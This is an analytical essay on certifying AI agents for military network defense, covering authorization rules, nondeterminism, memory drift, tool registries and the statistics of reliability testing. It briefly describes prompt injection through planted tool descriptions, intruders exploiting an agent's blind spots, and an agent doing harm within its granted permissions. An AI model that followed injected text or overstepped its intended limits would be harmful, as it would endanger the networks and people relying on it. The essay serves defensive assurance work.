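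This division of work is reasonable for many uses of AI. Suppose a model marks vehicles in aerial photographs for an analyst to check. If it mistakes a tractor for a tank, the analyst's work suffers but the network is no less secure. The authorizing official can concentrate on whether an intruder could steal the photographs or tamper with the model, and leave the unit that uses the model to judge its accuracy.

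It works less well for the host-isolation agent. If that agent wrongly cut off the fuel computer, its poor performance would take an essential service off the network, even though there was no intruder and the infrastructure did what its ATO allowed.

The official who authorized this agent might have had test results in the package, such as the share of past incidents in which it isolated the right computers. But the guide sets no minimum score for isolating a fuel computer at night without an analyst. A unit choosing a model for its general usefulness might not set one either, so the official and the unit could approve an agent without anyone deciding how often it may be wrong.

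### Where the agent falls between the rules

Categorization can also understate the stakes. The guide's security objectives concern harm to the information within a system. The host-isolation agent might hold nothing more sensitive than alerts and logs, but its permissions let it interrupt every computer on the network, including many outside its own authorization boundary. The guide tells owners to consider the system's mission and the effect on it, so a careful official could insist on a higher category, though one who looked mainly at the stored data might not.

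For connections across the boundary, the guide calls for an agreement that describes how the AI system will interact with the other system, partly to keep defenders from mistaking the AI system's activity for an attack. This is a good precaution for an agent that runs scripts on other people's computers. The agreement can list the computers and accounts involved, but it can't include every script in advance, because the agent writes some of them during the run.

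Some parts of an agent also do not fit clearly into either infrastructure or model. The guide describes a model as an algorithm and a data set, which does not cover the agent's standing instructions, its notes from earlier runs or the wording of its tool descriptions, all of which affect what it does. A team could, and probably should, put them under configuration control as part of the infrastructure, but reviewing instructions as a configuration file would not show how the model will interpret them.

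Models also change, and adding one to a system that already has an ATO typically does not require a new authorization, although the relevant official can decide otherwise. A new model for marking photographs might miss a few more vehicles than the old one, but a new model in the host-isolation agent would decide which computers to isolate, with all the permissions of the old one.

Monitoring is supposed to catch problems that appear after approval, and the guide describes detecting departures from a model's "expected, trained behavior" as very important. The appliance's expected behavior is easy to define because its rules specify it. For an agent that takes different steps on different nights, an unusual sequence of commands may be a mistake or a good response to an unusual intrusion. People may also be slow to investigate. *DOW CIO Issues Memo on Cybersecurity Service Provider Certification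 Requirements* (Edwards, 2026) reports that a July 2026 memo gives the organizations monitoring military networks up to 72 hours to triage an incident and up to 24 hours to report one. These are maximums, and people would complain much sooner if a fuel computer stopped working, but an agent can cut off many computers in a few minutes.

The rules allow an official to ask for more. The official could require an analyst to approve every isolation, keep the fuel computer off the list of computers the agent can reach, or refuse the ATO. DoDI 8510.01 also requires the official to have expertise in the relevant technology. But an overworked official who followed the AI guide closely could assemble a complete package without finding out how the agent chooses between two computers.

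### New rules for agents

Congress has also directed the department, in section 1513 of the 2026 defense authorization act, to develop a framework of physical and cyber security standards for the AI it acquires. The framework is meant to address threats such as theft, tampering and poisoned training data, which are real dangers for an agent with access to a military network. But a model that nobody has stolen or poisoned can still misread a log, and the framework would have to go beyond the usual concerns of computer security to address such errors.

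NIST is working on a series of overlays that are closer to the daily needs of an authorizing official. An overlay adapts NIST's catalog of controls to a particular kind of system by selecting controls, modifying them and adding advice. NIST's *COSAiS Use Cases* includes one overlay for a single agent and one for several agents working together.

Neither agent overlay seems close to completion. NIST released a concept paper for the series in August 2025 and an annotated outline for predictive AI, such as software that screens job applicants, in January 2026. In October 2026, NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems* still listed the two agent overlays as proposed use cases, with no draft of either. NIST had renamed the project because an executive order required federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" instead of "Artificial Intelligence".

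With a finished overlay, each official would not have to work out which controls an agent needs. The overlay could, for instance, specify how narrow an agent's permissions should be and what its log must record. NIST intends the overlays to protect the confidentiality, integrity and availability of information, so they will probably be less useful for judging whether an agent's decisions are good.

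The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners released *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* in May 2026. The model is central to the guidance's definition of an agent, but it is the part that doesn't need an authority to operate (ATO) under the US department's process. The guidance is advice, and an American authorizing official who follows it still has to decide whether to accept the risk.

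Brian Hermann, who is in charge of acquiring cyber programs at DISA, spoke about that decision at TechNet Cyber in June 2026. MeriTalk reported that he wants to automate 75 to 80 percent of what a defensive cyber operator does each day, so that operators can concentrate on harder problems. He thinks AI will have to make some defensive decisions without waiting for a person, because adversaries are using AI too. But the department was not ready to let it do so at scale. "We have to know how to feel confident that those could be accredited decisions," he said. He also worried that an adversary might hijack or poison the AI.

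Hermann would start by having AI write response rules for people to review and approve. The existing process can accommodate this fairly easily, because a proposed rule to block one address on one port is as readable as one an administrator wrote, and staff can test it before switching it on. The next step would be to let such rules take effect immediately. Hermann said the rules would probably not be perfect and the department would have to learn how to reach that stage. An official who approved that step would be accepting the risk of rules that did not exist yet.

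## Which assumptions behind certification does an agent break?

A laboratory tests an intrusion prevention appliance with traffic that it generates itself. An official then relies on the results, perhaps for years, on a network that the laboratory has never seen. This is reasonable only if six assumptions roughly hold:

1. Engineers can list the product's functions.
2. A test gives the same result when someone repeats it.
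3. Inputs fall into classes, and the product treats every member of a class alike.
4. The configuration in use is the one the laboratory tested.
5. The owner knows the system's boundary and everything connected to it.
6. Harm appears as a departure from the specification.

The appliance meets all six assumptions closely enough for certification. The host-isolation agent in its ordinary form violates all six, although engineers can fix some of these violations.

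European law relies on similar assumptions. The EU AI Act borrows its method from product safety law, so the maker of a high-risk system must show that it meets the Act's requirements before selling it. The Act exempts AI used exclusively for military purposes. In *Regulating AI Agents*, Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026) argue that the Act tacitly assumes that a system has clear limits when it enters service, that its risks stay fairly stable, and that responsibility divides neatly among the companies involved. They think this approach may work for many conventional AI systems but not for agents.

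### Listing the functions

With NIAP's list of reactions, the laboratory can tell when it has finished testing, and the official can rule out actions that aren't on the list. For example, none of the listed reactions deletes a file from the fuel server, so nobody needs to test whether the appliance might do that.

The agent's developer could list its five tools. In *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026), Nannini, Smith and colleagues recommend a similar but exhaustive inventory of an agent's external actions, the data it handles, the systems it connects to and the people it affects. They explain that the inventory is not enough because the number of possible paths multiplies with every step, so nobody can fully describe the agent's behavior before use except in trivial cases.

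The number of paths is a weak argument by itself, because the appliance can also receive more sequences of packets than anyone could count, and laboratories certify it without trying them all. But the appliance's rules determine the right reaction even to an untried sequence, whereas an inventory of the agent's tools does not determine the right reaction to anything. An official could learn from the inventory that the agent can query logs, run scripts and isolate computers, but not when it will do so. The official also could not rule out that one of the agent's scripts will delete that file from the fuel server.

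Standards writers have already had this problem with browsers. The EU's Cyber Resilience Act sets security requirements for software and connected devices, and European standards bodies are writing 26 standards under it for particular types of product, including firewalls, VPNs and browsers. None covers AI agents. Nannini and colleagues report that the browser group agreed to leave out browsers with agent functions because there was too little experience with them and the technology was not stable enough to standardize.

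### Repeating a test

Comparing the appliance with a signature on and off is useful only because the appliance is consistent. If it blocked the same traffic on some nights but not others, the evaluator could not tell whether the signature had made the difference.

Agents vary in this way partly by design. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. It computes a score for every possible next token, and the software around it converts the scores into probabilities and uses them to draw a token at random. A setting called temperature controls how often the software picks a less likely token. If two tokens' scores differ by d and the temperature is T, the odds of drawing the higher-scoring one rather than the other are e<sup>d/T</sup> to 1.

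Suppose the agent is about to name a tool, and "isolate" scores one point more than "query". At temperature 1, the odds favor "isolate" by about 2.7 to 1, so if these were the only two candidates, the agent would query the logs in roughly one run out of four. At temperature 0.1, the odds are about 22,000 to 1. At temperature 0, the software always picks the highest-scoring candidate instead of sampling.

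An official might therefore insist on temperature 0. But *Validating Formal Specifications with LLM-generated Test Cases* (2025) notes that GPT-5, for example, does not let users set the temperature. Even at temperature 0, the same question often gets different answers.

### Eighty answers at temperature zero

*Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, published by the American AI company Thinking Machines Lab in September 2025, investigated why a language model can give different answers to the same prompt at temperature 0. Researchers gave an open model, Qwen3-235B, the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at that setting. They got 80 different answers, and the most common one came up 78 times. All 1,000 answers were identical for the first 102 tokens, which included Feynman's date of birth. At the 103rd token, 992 answers went on to "Queens, New York" and eight to "New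 York City".

These differences begin with rounding. Computers keep only a limited number of digits, so the order in which they add numbers can change the total. For example, adding 0.1 to 10<sup>20</sup> and then subtracting 10<sup>20</sup> gives 0, because rounding drops the 0.1, but subtracting 10<sup>20</sup> from itself and then adding 0.1 gives 0.1. A model adds up a huge number of products to score each token, and a tiny change in the totals can reverse the ranking of two tokens with nearly equal scores.

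Thinking Machines Lab found that a model's answers vary for reasons other than the common explanation, which was that graphics processors (GPUs) do many additions in parallel and combine them in whatever order they finish. A GPU that multiplied the same two matrices 1,000 times got exactly the same result every time.

The variation comes from other people's requests. A server saves time by processing several requests together in a batch, and its software may split up the additions differently depending on the batch's size. That size depends on how busy the server is, so one user's answer can depend on how many other people are using the model at that moment. If every alert started a run of the host-isolation agent, the server might be much busier during a real attack than it was in the laboratory.

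The researchers fixed this by rewriting the three operations that add up long lists of numbers so that the order of addition does not depend on batch size. All 1,000 answers were then identical. The new software was slower, taking 42 seconds instead of 26 to process 1,000 requests in a separate test on a smaller model. Later that month, LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) reported an average slowdown of about 34 percent with the same approach. LMSYS's software also lets users choose a seed, the starting point for the random draws, so they can repeat a run even above temperature 0.

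Getting repeatable answers from a model requires control of the server it runs on. *Sharing State Between Prompts and Programs* (2025) notes that temperature 0 does not make closed models repeatable, but that developers could get repeatable runs from an open model on their own machines. A military organization that hosted its own model could probably do the same if it accepted the slowdown. It would also have to keep the same hardware and software versions, because the same matrix multiplication may give a different value on another GPU, according to Thinking Machines Lab.

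This would make the model repeatable but not the network it works on. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, also mention tools and timing as sources of variation. The host-isolation agent's log query might return every login one night and time out halfway through on another. A query at 02:11 might include a login that had not happened at 02:10. The laboratory can remove these differences by using simulated tools that always give the same reply, but the agent will face them again on a live network.

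### What small differences do to a run

Bjarnason and colleagues ran agents on 500 real programming problems, repeating each problem ten times in each of twelve configurations, for a total of 60,000 runs. Within a configuration, the share of problems solved varied by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points from one attempt to another, and setting the temperature to 0 did not remove the variation. One agent solved 34.4 percent of the problems on an average attempt, but they estimated that it would solve only 15.5 percent five times in a row.

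In one pair of runs at temperature 0, a model wrote the same 93 tokens of reasoning, then continued with "Let me search" in one run and "Let me check" in the other. In the first run, it guessed which file it needed, searched only there, and put its new code in the wrong place. In the second, it searched the whole folder and solved the problem. Each new token depends on everything the model has already written, so a trivial difference in wording can grow into a different plan.

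Long runs are especially hard to repeat. *Agentic Security* (2026), a study of agents that test networks for weaknesses, gives an upper limit of κ<sup>L</sup> on the chance that two runs match, where L is the number of random decisions in a run and each decision has a probability of at most κ of coming out the same way twice. If κ is 95 percent, the limit is about 36 percent for twenty decisions and 0.6 percent for a hundred. The study therefore recommends moving decisions out of the model where possible, for example by looking up the severity of a finding in a table.

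Much of this variation is harmless. Yagubyan (2026), in *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?*, ran six models ten times each on 19 office tasks, with simulated tools that always gave the same reply. The agents mostly called the same tools in the same order (an average similarity of 0.87 out of 1) but varied more in the inputs they gave them (0.69). The differences in inputs did not predict failure, probably because many were as minor as "alice" instead of "Alice". *Validating Formal Specifications with LLM-generated Test Cases* found that GPT-5 succeeded close to 96 percent of the time in each of three rounds, even though individual answers could differ.

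But the name of the computer to isolate is also an input the agent gives to a tool. *Same Patient, Different Order* (2026) studied agents that place clinical orders. In one set-up, a Llama model placed different orders across identical runs in 28 of 43 cases. The medication differed in five of these and the dose in three. The pass-or-fail result often hid such differences. In 38 cases across all the set-ups, the orders differed but the result stayed the same, and in 36 of those the agent failed all five runs. Five failures look consistent in a report, even though different wrong orders could cause different kinds of harm.

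These studies used models that were no longer among the strongest by October 2026, and newer ones may vary less. The best model in the experiment by Bjarnason and colleagues solved 63.5 percent of problems on average and an estimated 49.1 percent five times in a row, a much smaller relative drop. However, *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) concludes that greater capability does not automatically bring greater reliability, so testers need to measure the two separately.

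### Why a repeatable agent would still be uncertifiable

If the engineers solved all of this and the agent always responded to the same text in the same way, the laboratory could repeat any test. But the same text would almost never occur again, because alerts and logs contain times, addresses, account names and other details of that night's events. The official therefore needs to know how the agent responds to alerts that resemble the tested one.

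The laboratory can answer that for the appliance because the evaluator knows before testing what makes two inputs, such as two altered update files, equivalent.

A tester could define a class such as "port scan from an office workstation, with an unfamiliar program running", but nobody knows whether the agent would treat all its members alike. It might isolate the workstation if the program is called "netprobe" and leave it alone if the program is called "it-netprobe". Whether it looks at the fuel computer might depend on the order of two log entries.

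*AgentDiff* (2026) studied this kind of sensitivity by changing the form of a task while keeping its requirements the same. Rewording the content made agents' runs diverge more deeply than changing the layout did. Benchmark scores alone can hide this sensitivity, because an agent that keeps its answer when the wording changes can get the same score as one that reasons differently each time.

A product can be certifiable even if a small change to its input completely changes its output. Changing one character of a message changes a hash function's whole result, but evaluators can check that result against a trusted implementation, which gives the right answer for any message. The agent has no such reference, so to judge its response to a new alert, someone has to investigate the alert and decide what the agent should have done, and two experienced analysts might disagree.

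Vague instructions probably make this worse. In Yagubyan's experiment, agents' tool inputs had a similarity of 0.72 on clearly specified tasks and 0.52 on ambiguous ones. "Contain intrusions and keep essential services running" is closer to an ambiguous task, because the agent must decide which services are essential and what to do when the two aims conflict.

### Changes without notice

A site can compare the appliance's version number and settings with those in its certificate and security plan. If an administrator installs a patch, the number changes. An agent can change in ways that leave much less of a trace:

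| What changes | Who changes it | What the site might see |
|---|---|---|
| The model behind a hosted service | The vendor | The same model name at the same address |
| The description of a tool | The team that maintains the tool | The same tool with the same permissions |
| The agent's memory | The agent, during its work | A slightly longer file of notes |
| The standing instructions | An administrator who wants fewer false alarms | One edited sentence |

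Memory is the strangest of these because the agent's own work changes how it behaves. Suppose it isolates a workstation in March, and an analyst reverses the isolation because the program that triggered it was the IT department's scanner. The agent makes a note to ignore that program. In June an intruder gives a tool the same name, and the agent ignores it. The agent's behavior has changed since the official signed the authorization, even though nobody has installed anything or changed a setting.

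European law requires a new assessment after a "substantial modification", which is a change that the original assessment did not foresee and that affects the system's compliance or intended purpose. Nannini and colleagues conclude that an agent choosing from a documented list of tools has not been substantially modified, provided the maker foresaw and tested that behavior. They consider retraining the model on data from live use a likely substantial modification if the original assessment did not cover it. The hardest case is gradual drift, in which an agent builds up memory or finds new ways to combine its tools. The European Commission's guidance was written with separate software updates in mind, and gradual drift involves no single update to assess.

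Nannini and colleagues recommend saving dated copies of the agent's tool list, memory and rules, and comparing its behavior with what the assessors saw. Without such records, staff investigating a strange action cannot tell whether the agent has changed or whether it would occasionally have done the same thing on the day of the test. They also say that high-risk agents whose drift nobody can trace cannot currently meet the essential requirements of the EU AI Act. The EU has since postponed the requirements for high-risk systems to December 2027 or August 2028, depending on the type of system.

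A military site can prevent many of these changes by hosting a fixed copy of the model, putting the instructions and tool descriptions under version control, and erasing the memory after each run. The agent would then have no record of the March mistake and might repeat it every Monday, but the official would know which agent was running.

### Tools found at run time

The appliance's connections appear on a network diagram, and an agent's can too if its developer fixes the list of tools. But some agents can search a registry, a directory of available services, and connect to a tool not on their original list. While trying to learn what the fuel computer is for, the host-isolation agent might find a logistics unit's equipment database and send it the computer's name and address. The database's answer would then influence whether the agent isolates the computer, even though no assessor had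 examined the database.

The EU AI Act requires the maker of a high-risk system to have written agreements with the companies that supply its tools and components, covering the information and access needed for compliance. Nannini and colleagues point out that nobody can sign such an agreement with a supplier the agent has not yet discovered. The assessment then becomes "a snapshot of a tool catalogue the deployed system may have already left behind". When they wrote in April 2026, neither the draft European standards nor any published guidance addressed this problem. An American official would face the same difficulty with the agreements that the US guide calls for when a system connects to others.

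Someone could also plant a malicious tool in the registry. The agent reads a tool's description before using it, and the model could follow text in that description as an instruction. This attack is called prompt injection.

Turning off the agent's search for new tools is probably the right precaution for a military network. The "run a script" tool would still let the agent contact any computer that its account and the network allow, so the owner also has to enforce the boundary through account and network permissions.

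Even when an agent's connections are fixed, the people around it affect what it does. Gardhouse and colleagues recount how Anthropic had its Claude model run a small vending machine business. An improved version did much better in Anthropic's offices, but the same system lost more than $1,000 at the *Wall Street Journal*'s headquarters, where it gave away a PlayStation 5 and ordered live fish. An official deciding whether to accept another base's authorization of an agent would have to ask how much of the agent's good record depended on the people at that base.

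### Harm within the rules

When the appliance fails a test, it has violated its specification, for example by letting through a packet it should have dropped or installing an update it should have refused.

Suppose the agent isolated the fuel computer when there was no intruder. It used a tool the official had approved, gave the name of a real computer, stayed within its permissions and recorded the action correctly, so an automatic comparison with the specification would find nothing wrong. Nannini and colleagues cite a survey of attacks on agents that describes a similar pattern, in which an agent does harm using only permissions it was legitimately given. According to the survey, existing defenses do not prevent this.

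The developer could try to write a better specification, and part of this is easy. Ordinary software can enforce a rule such as "Never isolate these twelve computers." The rule "Never isolate an essential computer unless the intruder is about to spread from it" is much closer to what the commander wants, but applying it requires the same judgement that the laboratory was supposed to test. Whether the computer is essential may depend on a delivery due at three in the morning, and it may not be clear until the next day, if ever, whether the intruder was about to spread.

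Product regulation tends to leave this gap open. Nannini and colleagues note that the Cyber Resilience Act can require an agent to be secure against attackers but cannot require that it do no harm to people in normal operation. The American guide has a similar effect because it separates security from model performance.

### Is the difference only one of degree?

A skeptical engineer might reply that large conventional software does not satisfy these assumptions either. Nobody has a complete list of what people can do with an operating system. Programs with many parallel processes sometimes fail because of timing, in ways testers may never reproduce. Security products receive new content every day, and a single data file of this kind set off the CrowdStrike outage. Many of these products also depend on cloud services outside the customer's control. Officials authorize such software anyway,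 so it seems unfair to hold an agent to a standard that this software does not meet.

The engineer is right about repeatability. Conventional programs also behave differently from run to run, and a site that runs an agent's model on its own servers could make the model more repeatable than some of the software the site already uses. Randomness is one of the easier faults to fix, although people who argue against certifying agents often begin with it.

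The objection is also mostly right about configuration and connections. Ivanti's certificate was out of date almost immediately, and an agent with a fixed model, no memory between runs and a closed list of tools might change less in a year than a firewall. Updates are still harder to judge for an agent, because the vendor of a new model can report higher scores but cannot list the alerts to which the model will now respond differently. A firewall vendor can list what changed and rerun the old tests with the same expected results.

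The objection is partly right about the list of functions. Scripting languages can also do almost anything, and they are common on military computers. But a person wrote or at least approved the scripts these languages run, whereas an agent writes its own.

Despite this objection, the assumption about classes of input does not hold for agents. When a mistake in conventional software breaks the assumption, correcting the mistake restores it. The length check that CrowdStrike added after the outage, for example, applies to every future file. If the agent misjudges the fuel computer, there is no equivalent line of code to correct. The developer can add a sentence to the instructions or retrain the model, but then has to test again to see whether the change fixed similar cases or broke others.

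Despite this objection, the assumption that harm departs from the specification still fails for an agent. A badly chosen threshold also does harm while the appliance works as specified, but it is a written rule that a colleague could have questioned beforehand. No one can question the agent's decision about the fuel computer beforehand, because it does not exist until the agent makes it.

A malware detector that learned from examples also has these two failings, since it has no readable rule for each file and may treat two similar files differently. The existing process handles this largely by excluding learned behavior from evaluation, as NIAP does with the rules that an appliance writes for itself. This does limited damage when the software can only raise an alert or quarantine a file, but for the host-isolation agent it excludes the decision that the official most needs to know about.

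The laboratory could still run the agent on thousands of alerts and count its mistakes. But without classes of input, each result is direct evidence about only one alert. To predict how the agent will handle the next alert, the laboratory would have to treat its tests as a statistical sample, which works only if the test alerts resemble those the agent will receive in use.

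## Why can't more testing close the gap?

Statistical sampling does not require a list of functions or classes of input. The laboratory draws alerts at random from a large collection, runs the host-isolation agent on each one, and counts how many times it isolates the wrong computer. An agent with 20 tools that takes 30 steps has 20<sup>30</sup>, or about 10<sup>39</sup>, possible sequences of tool calls, even ignoring the inputs to each tool. A random sample does not have to cover them all, just as a poll of a thousand voters can describe an electorate of millions. The number of runs needed depends on how rare a failure the official wants to rule out.

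More testing helps, and for failures that are only moderately rare, a laboratory could run enough tests. But an intruder has some control over which tasks the agent gets, so those tasks may not resemble the ones tested.

### What a clean record proves

Suppose the agent fails on a fraction p of its tasks. It gets one task right with probability 1 − p, and n independent tasks in a row with probability (1 − p)<sup>n</sup>. If this probability is 5 percent or less, an agent that fails at rate p or worse would rarely produce a clean record. An official who sees a clean record can then be 95 percent confident that the true rate is below p. Taking logarithms gives the number of runs:

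n ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p)

For small p, this is close to 3/p, which statisticians call the rule of three. The table assumes that each run takes ten minutes and that the deployed agent handles 1,000 tasks a day.

| Failure rate to rule out | Clean runs needed | Time for one copy of the agent | How often such a failure would occur in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 | 21 days | Every day |
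| 1 in 10,000 | 29,956 | 208 days | Every ten days |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | About 3 million | 57 years | Every 2.7 years |

These numbers are minimums because they assume the agent never fails during the test. If it fails once, ruling out a failure rate of one in 10,000 takes about 47,400 runs instead of 29,956. The agent must also be much more reliable than claimed to have a good chance of passing. To have a 90 percent chance of completing 29,956 runs without a failure, it would need a true failure rate of about one in 284,000.

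Public test sets for harmful behavior are far smaller. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) calculates that a model that gives a harmful answer to one prompt in 1,000 has a 73 percent chance of giving none on StrongREJECT, a set of 313 prompts. The largest set it reviews has 2,100 prompts, and a model that gives no harmful answers on that set supports only the claim that its rate is below one in 701. At that rate, an agent doing 1,000 tasks a day would fail more than once a day on average.

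### What engineers concluded in 1993

Aircraft and nuclear engineers faced this problem long before AI agents existed. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (Butler and Finelli, 1993), written at NASA, considers a system that is allowed a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour mission. At that rate, the system runs for an average of 10<sup>10</sup> hours, or 1.14 million years, before it fails. Testing 10,000 copies at once would still take an average of 114 years to produce one failure.

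The agent's target is much easier. One failure per million tasks, at 1,000 tasks a day, is about four failures per 100,000 hours, well within what Butler and Finelli call moderate reliability. Their result therefore does not make testing an agent hopeless, but it does apply to any failure that a commander could not tolerate even once in the life of a fleet of agents, such as cutting off every computer on a base during an attack.

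According to *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993), if an observer with no prior opinion about a program watches it run for a time t<sub>0</sub> without a failure, the chance that it will run for a further time t without one is t<sub>0</sub>/(t<sub>0</sub> + t). The chance of another failure-free period of the same length is therefore one half. By this reasoning, an agent that has passed 29,956 test runs has an even chance of getting through its first 30 days in service without a failure. This is consistent with the 95 percent claim, because a failure rate just under one in 10,000 would produce about three failures in those 30 days.

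An observer with good reasons to trust the program could be more confident, but Littlewood and Strigini found that such reasons add less than people expect. Suppose a developer's last eight agents all met their targets. If the ninth is similar and the observer began with no opinion of the developer, the expected chance that it will also meet its target is (8 + 1)/(8 + 2), or 90 percent. A clean test record raises confidence further, but not dramatically.

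Finding and fixing faults also brings diminishing returns, because testers find and remove the most frequent faults first. In Littlewood and Strigini's figures for a command and control system, total testing time grew almost twelvefold between the 40th and 130th failures, while the estimated average time to the next failure grew less than fourfold. A repair can also introduce a new fault, so testers have to run the program for a long time afterwards to regain confidence in it. Adding a sentence to an agent's instructions is a repair of this kind, so the count of failure-free runs should start again from zero.

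Another idea is to build two or three agents and let them act only when they agree. If three programs each failed independently on one input in a million, at least two would fail together on only about three inputs in a trillion. In an experiment described by Butler and Finelli, Knight and Leveson ran 27 versions of a program on a million inputs and found that the versions failed together much more often than independence would predict. Agents built on the same model, or on models that learned from much the same text, would probably misread some of the same logs. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (2026) notes that without an assumption about how failures are related, the whole group needs as much testing as a single system.

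Britain's nuclear industry responded by limiting how much it relied on software. Littlewood and Strigini cite guidelines under which nobody could assume that safety-critical software had a failure probability lower than one in 10,000 per demand. If a plant needed greater reliability, its designers had to provide it through separate safety mechanisms.

### Testing combinations

Testers of conventional software use a shortcut called combinatorial testing when a product has too many combinations of settings to try. *Software Fault Interactions and Implications for Software Testing* (Kuhn, Wallace and Gallo, 2004) gives the example of a device with 20 inputs that can each take ten values, which makes 10<sup>20</sup> combinations. If every fault depends on at most four inputs, testers need to try only every combination of values for each group of four. There are 4,845 groups with 10,000 combinations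 each, or about 48 million in total, but each test sets all 20 inputs and so covers one combination from every group. If no combination were ever repeated, 10,000 tests would be enough. In practice, about 20,000 are.

There is quite good evidence for the assumption that software failures depend on only a few conditions. Kuhn and colleagues analyzed 329 error reports from a NASA data system and reviewed earlier studies of other software, including medical devices, a browser and a web server. No failure in this software needed more than six conditions to trigger it, and many needed only one. A zero in one database field triggered the computer failure that disabled the warship USS *Yorktown*. The CrowdStrike outage also had a single trigger, a value other than a wildcard in field 21. NIST describes testing all four-way to six-way combinations of conditions as "effectively exhaustive", within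 reason.

Combinatorial testing should work well on the conventional parts of an agent, such as its permissions and the software that runs its tools. To use it on the model, testers would need a list of the factors that determine the model's choices. They could try ten attributes of an alert with four values each, such as the time of day, the role of the computer and the privileges of the account. About 500 to 800 runs would cover every four-way combination, so this is an efficient way to build a varied test set.

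The fault might still depend on something outside the list, such as a phrase in a log entry, because free text can take a practically unlimited number of values. Kuhn and colleagues group large ranges of values into classes, but the agent may not treat all members of a class alike. They also warn that the method may work less well for software whose behavior depends on sequences of events, as an agent's does.

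### When the formula holds

The formula assumes that the runs are independent, that the agent does not change, and that tasks occur in the same proportions in testing as in use. Engineers call these proportions the operational profile.

Repeating the same tasks reveals little about how a system will handle new ones. A laboratory that runs 30 alerts 1,000 times each has 30,000 runs but has tested only 30 situations. This distinction can make AI companies' reports hard to interpret. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) compared several results at or near zero. OpenAI's figure came from repeated attempts at one task. Anthropic's counted tasks, each with up to 30 attempts. For its Gemini report, Google allowed between 5 and 30 attempts at each task, depending on the task's complexity. Using any of these counts as n in the formula would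 give a misleading answer.

Keeping the agent fixed is easier, at least for a site that hosts its own model and erases the agent's memory after each run. But the evidence then applies only to that version, so if the unit wants a better model after six months, it cannot carry over the old model's clean record.

An agent's failure rate can depend heavily on the mix of tasks. Suppose the agent fails only on alerts about computers that control physical equipment, and on one in 2,000 of those. In the laboratory's collection, which comes mostly from offices, 1 percent of the alerts are of this kind, so the overall failure rate is one in 200,000 and the agent has an 86 percent chance of passing all 29,956 runs. On an air base where 20 percent of the alerts are of this kind, the same agent fails on one in 10,000 tasks. Littlewood and Strigini reported that an operating system's reliability differed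 greatly from one site to another, and that nobody knew how to use a measurement at one site to predict reliability at another.

An air base could largely correct this by drawing its test alerts from its own records. It could also collect evidence while the agent works under supervision, since the agent would then be handling the base's real tasks.

### When an intruder chooses the task

Neither correction works against an intruder, because intruders don't pick attacks at random from last year's records. Suppose the agent ignores any malicious program whose name begins with "it-", and one test alert in a million contains such a name. The agent would very probably pass 30,000 test runs. An intruder who discovered the flaw would use such a name in every attack, and the agent would miss them all.

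The intruder can succeed with a trick that rarely works. If a trick succeeds on 1 percent of attempts, 299 independent attempts give a 95 percent chance of at least one success, by the same formula the laboratory uses. Defenders might notice hundreds of attempts on a live network, but an intruder who knew that the agent used an open model could practice on another copy of the model first.

Fixed-function tools have a milder version of this problem. An intruder can look for traffic that no signature matches, but cannot make the appliance do anything outside its fixed list of responses. An agent that reads text from the network gives the intruder a way to influence each of its decisions.

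### Simulation at scale

The most practical way to shorten the testing times in the sample-size table is to run many copies of the agent at once. Ten thousand copies, each on its own simulated network, would finish 29,956 runs in half an hour instead of 208 days, and three million in about 50 hours instead of 57 years. This would be expensive but possible.

Someone still has to decide which runs were failures. Butler and Finelli pointed out that checking an answer often takes longer than producing it. At 15 minutes per run, one analyst would need nearly four years of full-time work to check 29,956 runs. Laboratories therefore often use another language model as a judge. *Noisy but Valid* (2026) proposes a statistical test whose pass mark allows for the judge's errors.

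How much the judge's errors matter depends on their kind. If the judge wrongly flags one good run in 1,000, people can check the 30 or so flagged runs by hand. If it misses a fifth of the failures at random, the laboratory needs about 37,400 clean runs instead of 29,956. But if the judge misreads the same log entries as the agent, no number of runs will reveal the mistake.

Testers also need a way to generate the simulated alerts. Tuan and Sanyal (2026), in *Toward Pre-Deployment Assurance for Enterprise AI Agents*, generated 1,800 test scenarios for banks, insurers and other regulated businesses. Their method starts from an ontology, a structured description of an industry's concepts and rules. Its scenarios covered 48.3 percent of the regulatory requirements they checked, against 33.1 percent for the usual method of inventing different kinds of user. The method also did better than asking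 a model for scenarios directly, but that difference was not statistically reliable.

So even the best method left out more than half of the requirements, in industries where the requirements are written down. Such scenarios can still find real faults. At a Vietnamese bank, Tuan and Sanyal's simulated tests traced two missed matches with a United Nations sanctions list to a rule that dropped the accents from Vietnamese names.

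A laboratory can also save runs by splitting a rare failure into stages. Suppose the agent looks at the fuel computer in one run out of 20, mistakes a harmless program there for an intruder's tool in one of 50 such cases, and then isolates the computer completely in one of ten of those. The whole failure then has a probability of 1/20 × 1/50 × 1/10, or one in 10,000. Testers can save the state of the agent and the network at the end of each stage and start new runs from there, so a few thousand short runs could estimate each fraction. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* uses this idea, known as multilevel splitting, to certify an agent's risk over a whole campaign. It is probably the most efficient way to measure a failure whose route the testers already know. It would miss a failure by another route, such as an agent skipping the isolation tool and writing a script that switches off the fuel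 computer's network card.

### Automated red teaming

Automated red teaming imitates an intruder better than testing on random alerts does. One model writes attacks on another, keeps those that nearly work, and tries to improve them. This can find in an afternoon a failure that a million runs on random alerts might miss, and the developer can then try to fix it.

A failure found in this way is real, but its frequency in the search is a poor guide to how often it will occur in use. If the search finds nothing, the official can conclude only that this attacker, with this budget and these methods, did not succeed. That is worth knowing, especially if the budget was large, but it does not give a failure rate. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) notes that a search can find failures that are too rare to matter and can miss others because it was looking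 at the wrong kind of input.

### Forecasting from near misses

Jones and colleagues, most of them at Anthropic, developed a way to estimate the risk of failures that have not happened yet. They measure how likely each input is to produce the bad behavior, while an ordinary test records only whether the model failed. An input that has never produced the behavior can still have a very small probability of doing so. In a large deployment, most of the risk often comes from the few inputs with the highest probabilities.

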